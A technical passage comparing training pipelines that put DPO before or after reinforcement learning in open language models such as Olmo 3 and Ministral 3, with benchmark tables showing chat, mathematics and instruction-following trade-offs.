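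Developers who add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks differ on whether preference optimization should come before or after it. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Mistral puts DPO last for its reasoning models. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 8B, a recent open model, also has reinforcement learning before DPO, followed by a final alignment stage.

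Ettinger and colleagues tested whether DPO was worth including in the 7-billion-parameter Think model:

| Training | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.2 points even when reinforcement learning followed. Each result comes from a single run, and a third of the gain comes from GPQA, a science test on which scores vary a lot between runs. The experiment also didn't include reinforcement learning followed by DPO, so it is evidence for using DPO but not for putting it before reinforcement learning.

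The scores of the 32-billion-parameter Think model suggest a drawback of ending with reinforcement learning:

| Stage | AlpacaEval (chat) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | IFBench (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.1 | 66.2 | 37.0 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 70.7 | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 74.2 | 72.5 | 47.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 69.1 | 78.1 | 68.1 |

As mathematics and instruction-following improved, the chat score fell back to where it had been before DPO, even though the reinforcement learning included chat prompts scored by a judge model.

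Mistral had a related problem. Its reasoning models were worse at conversation, so it put DPO last. Chat scores then improved substantially for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The 3-billion-parameter model hardly improved on public benchmarks, but Mistral released the DPO version because it did better in the company's own human evaluations. Ending with DPO could undo some of the progress in mathematics, but *Ministral 3* gives no before-and-after scores to show whether it did.
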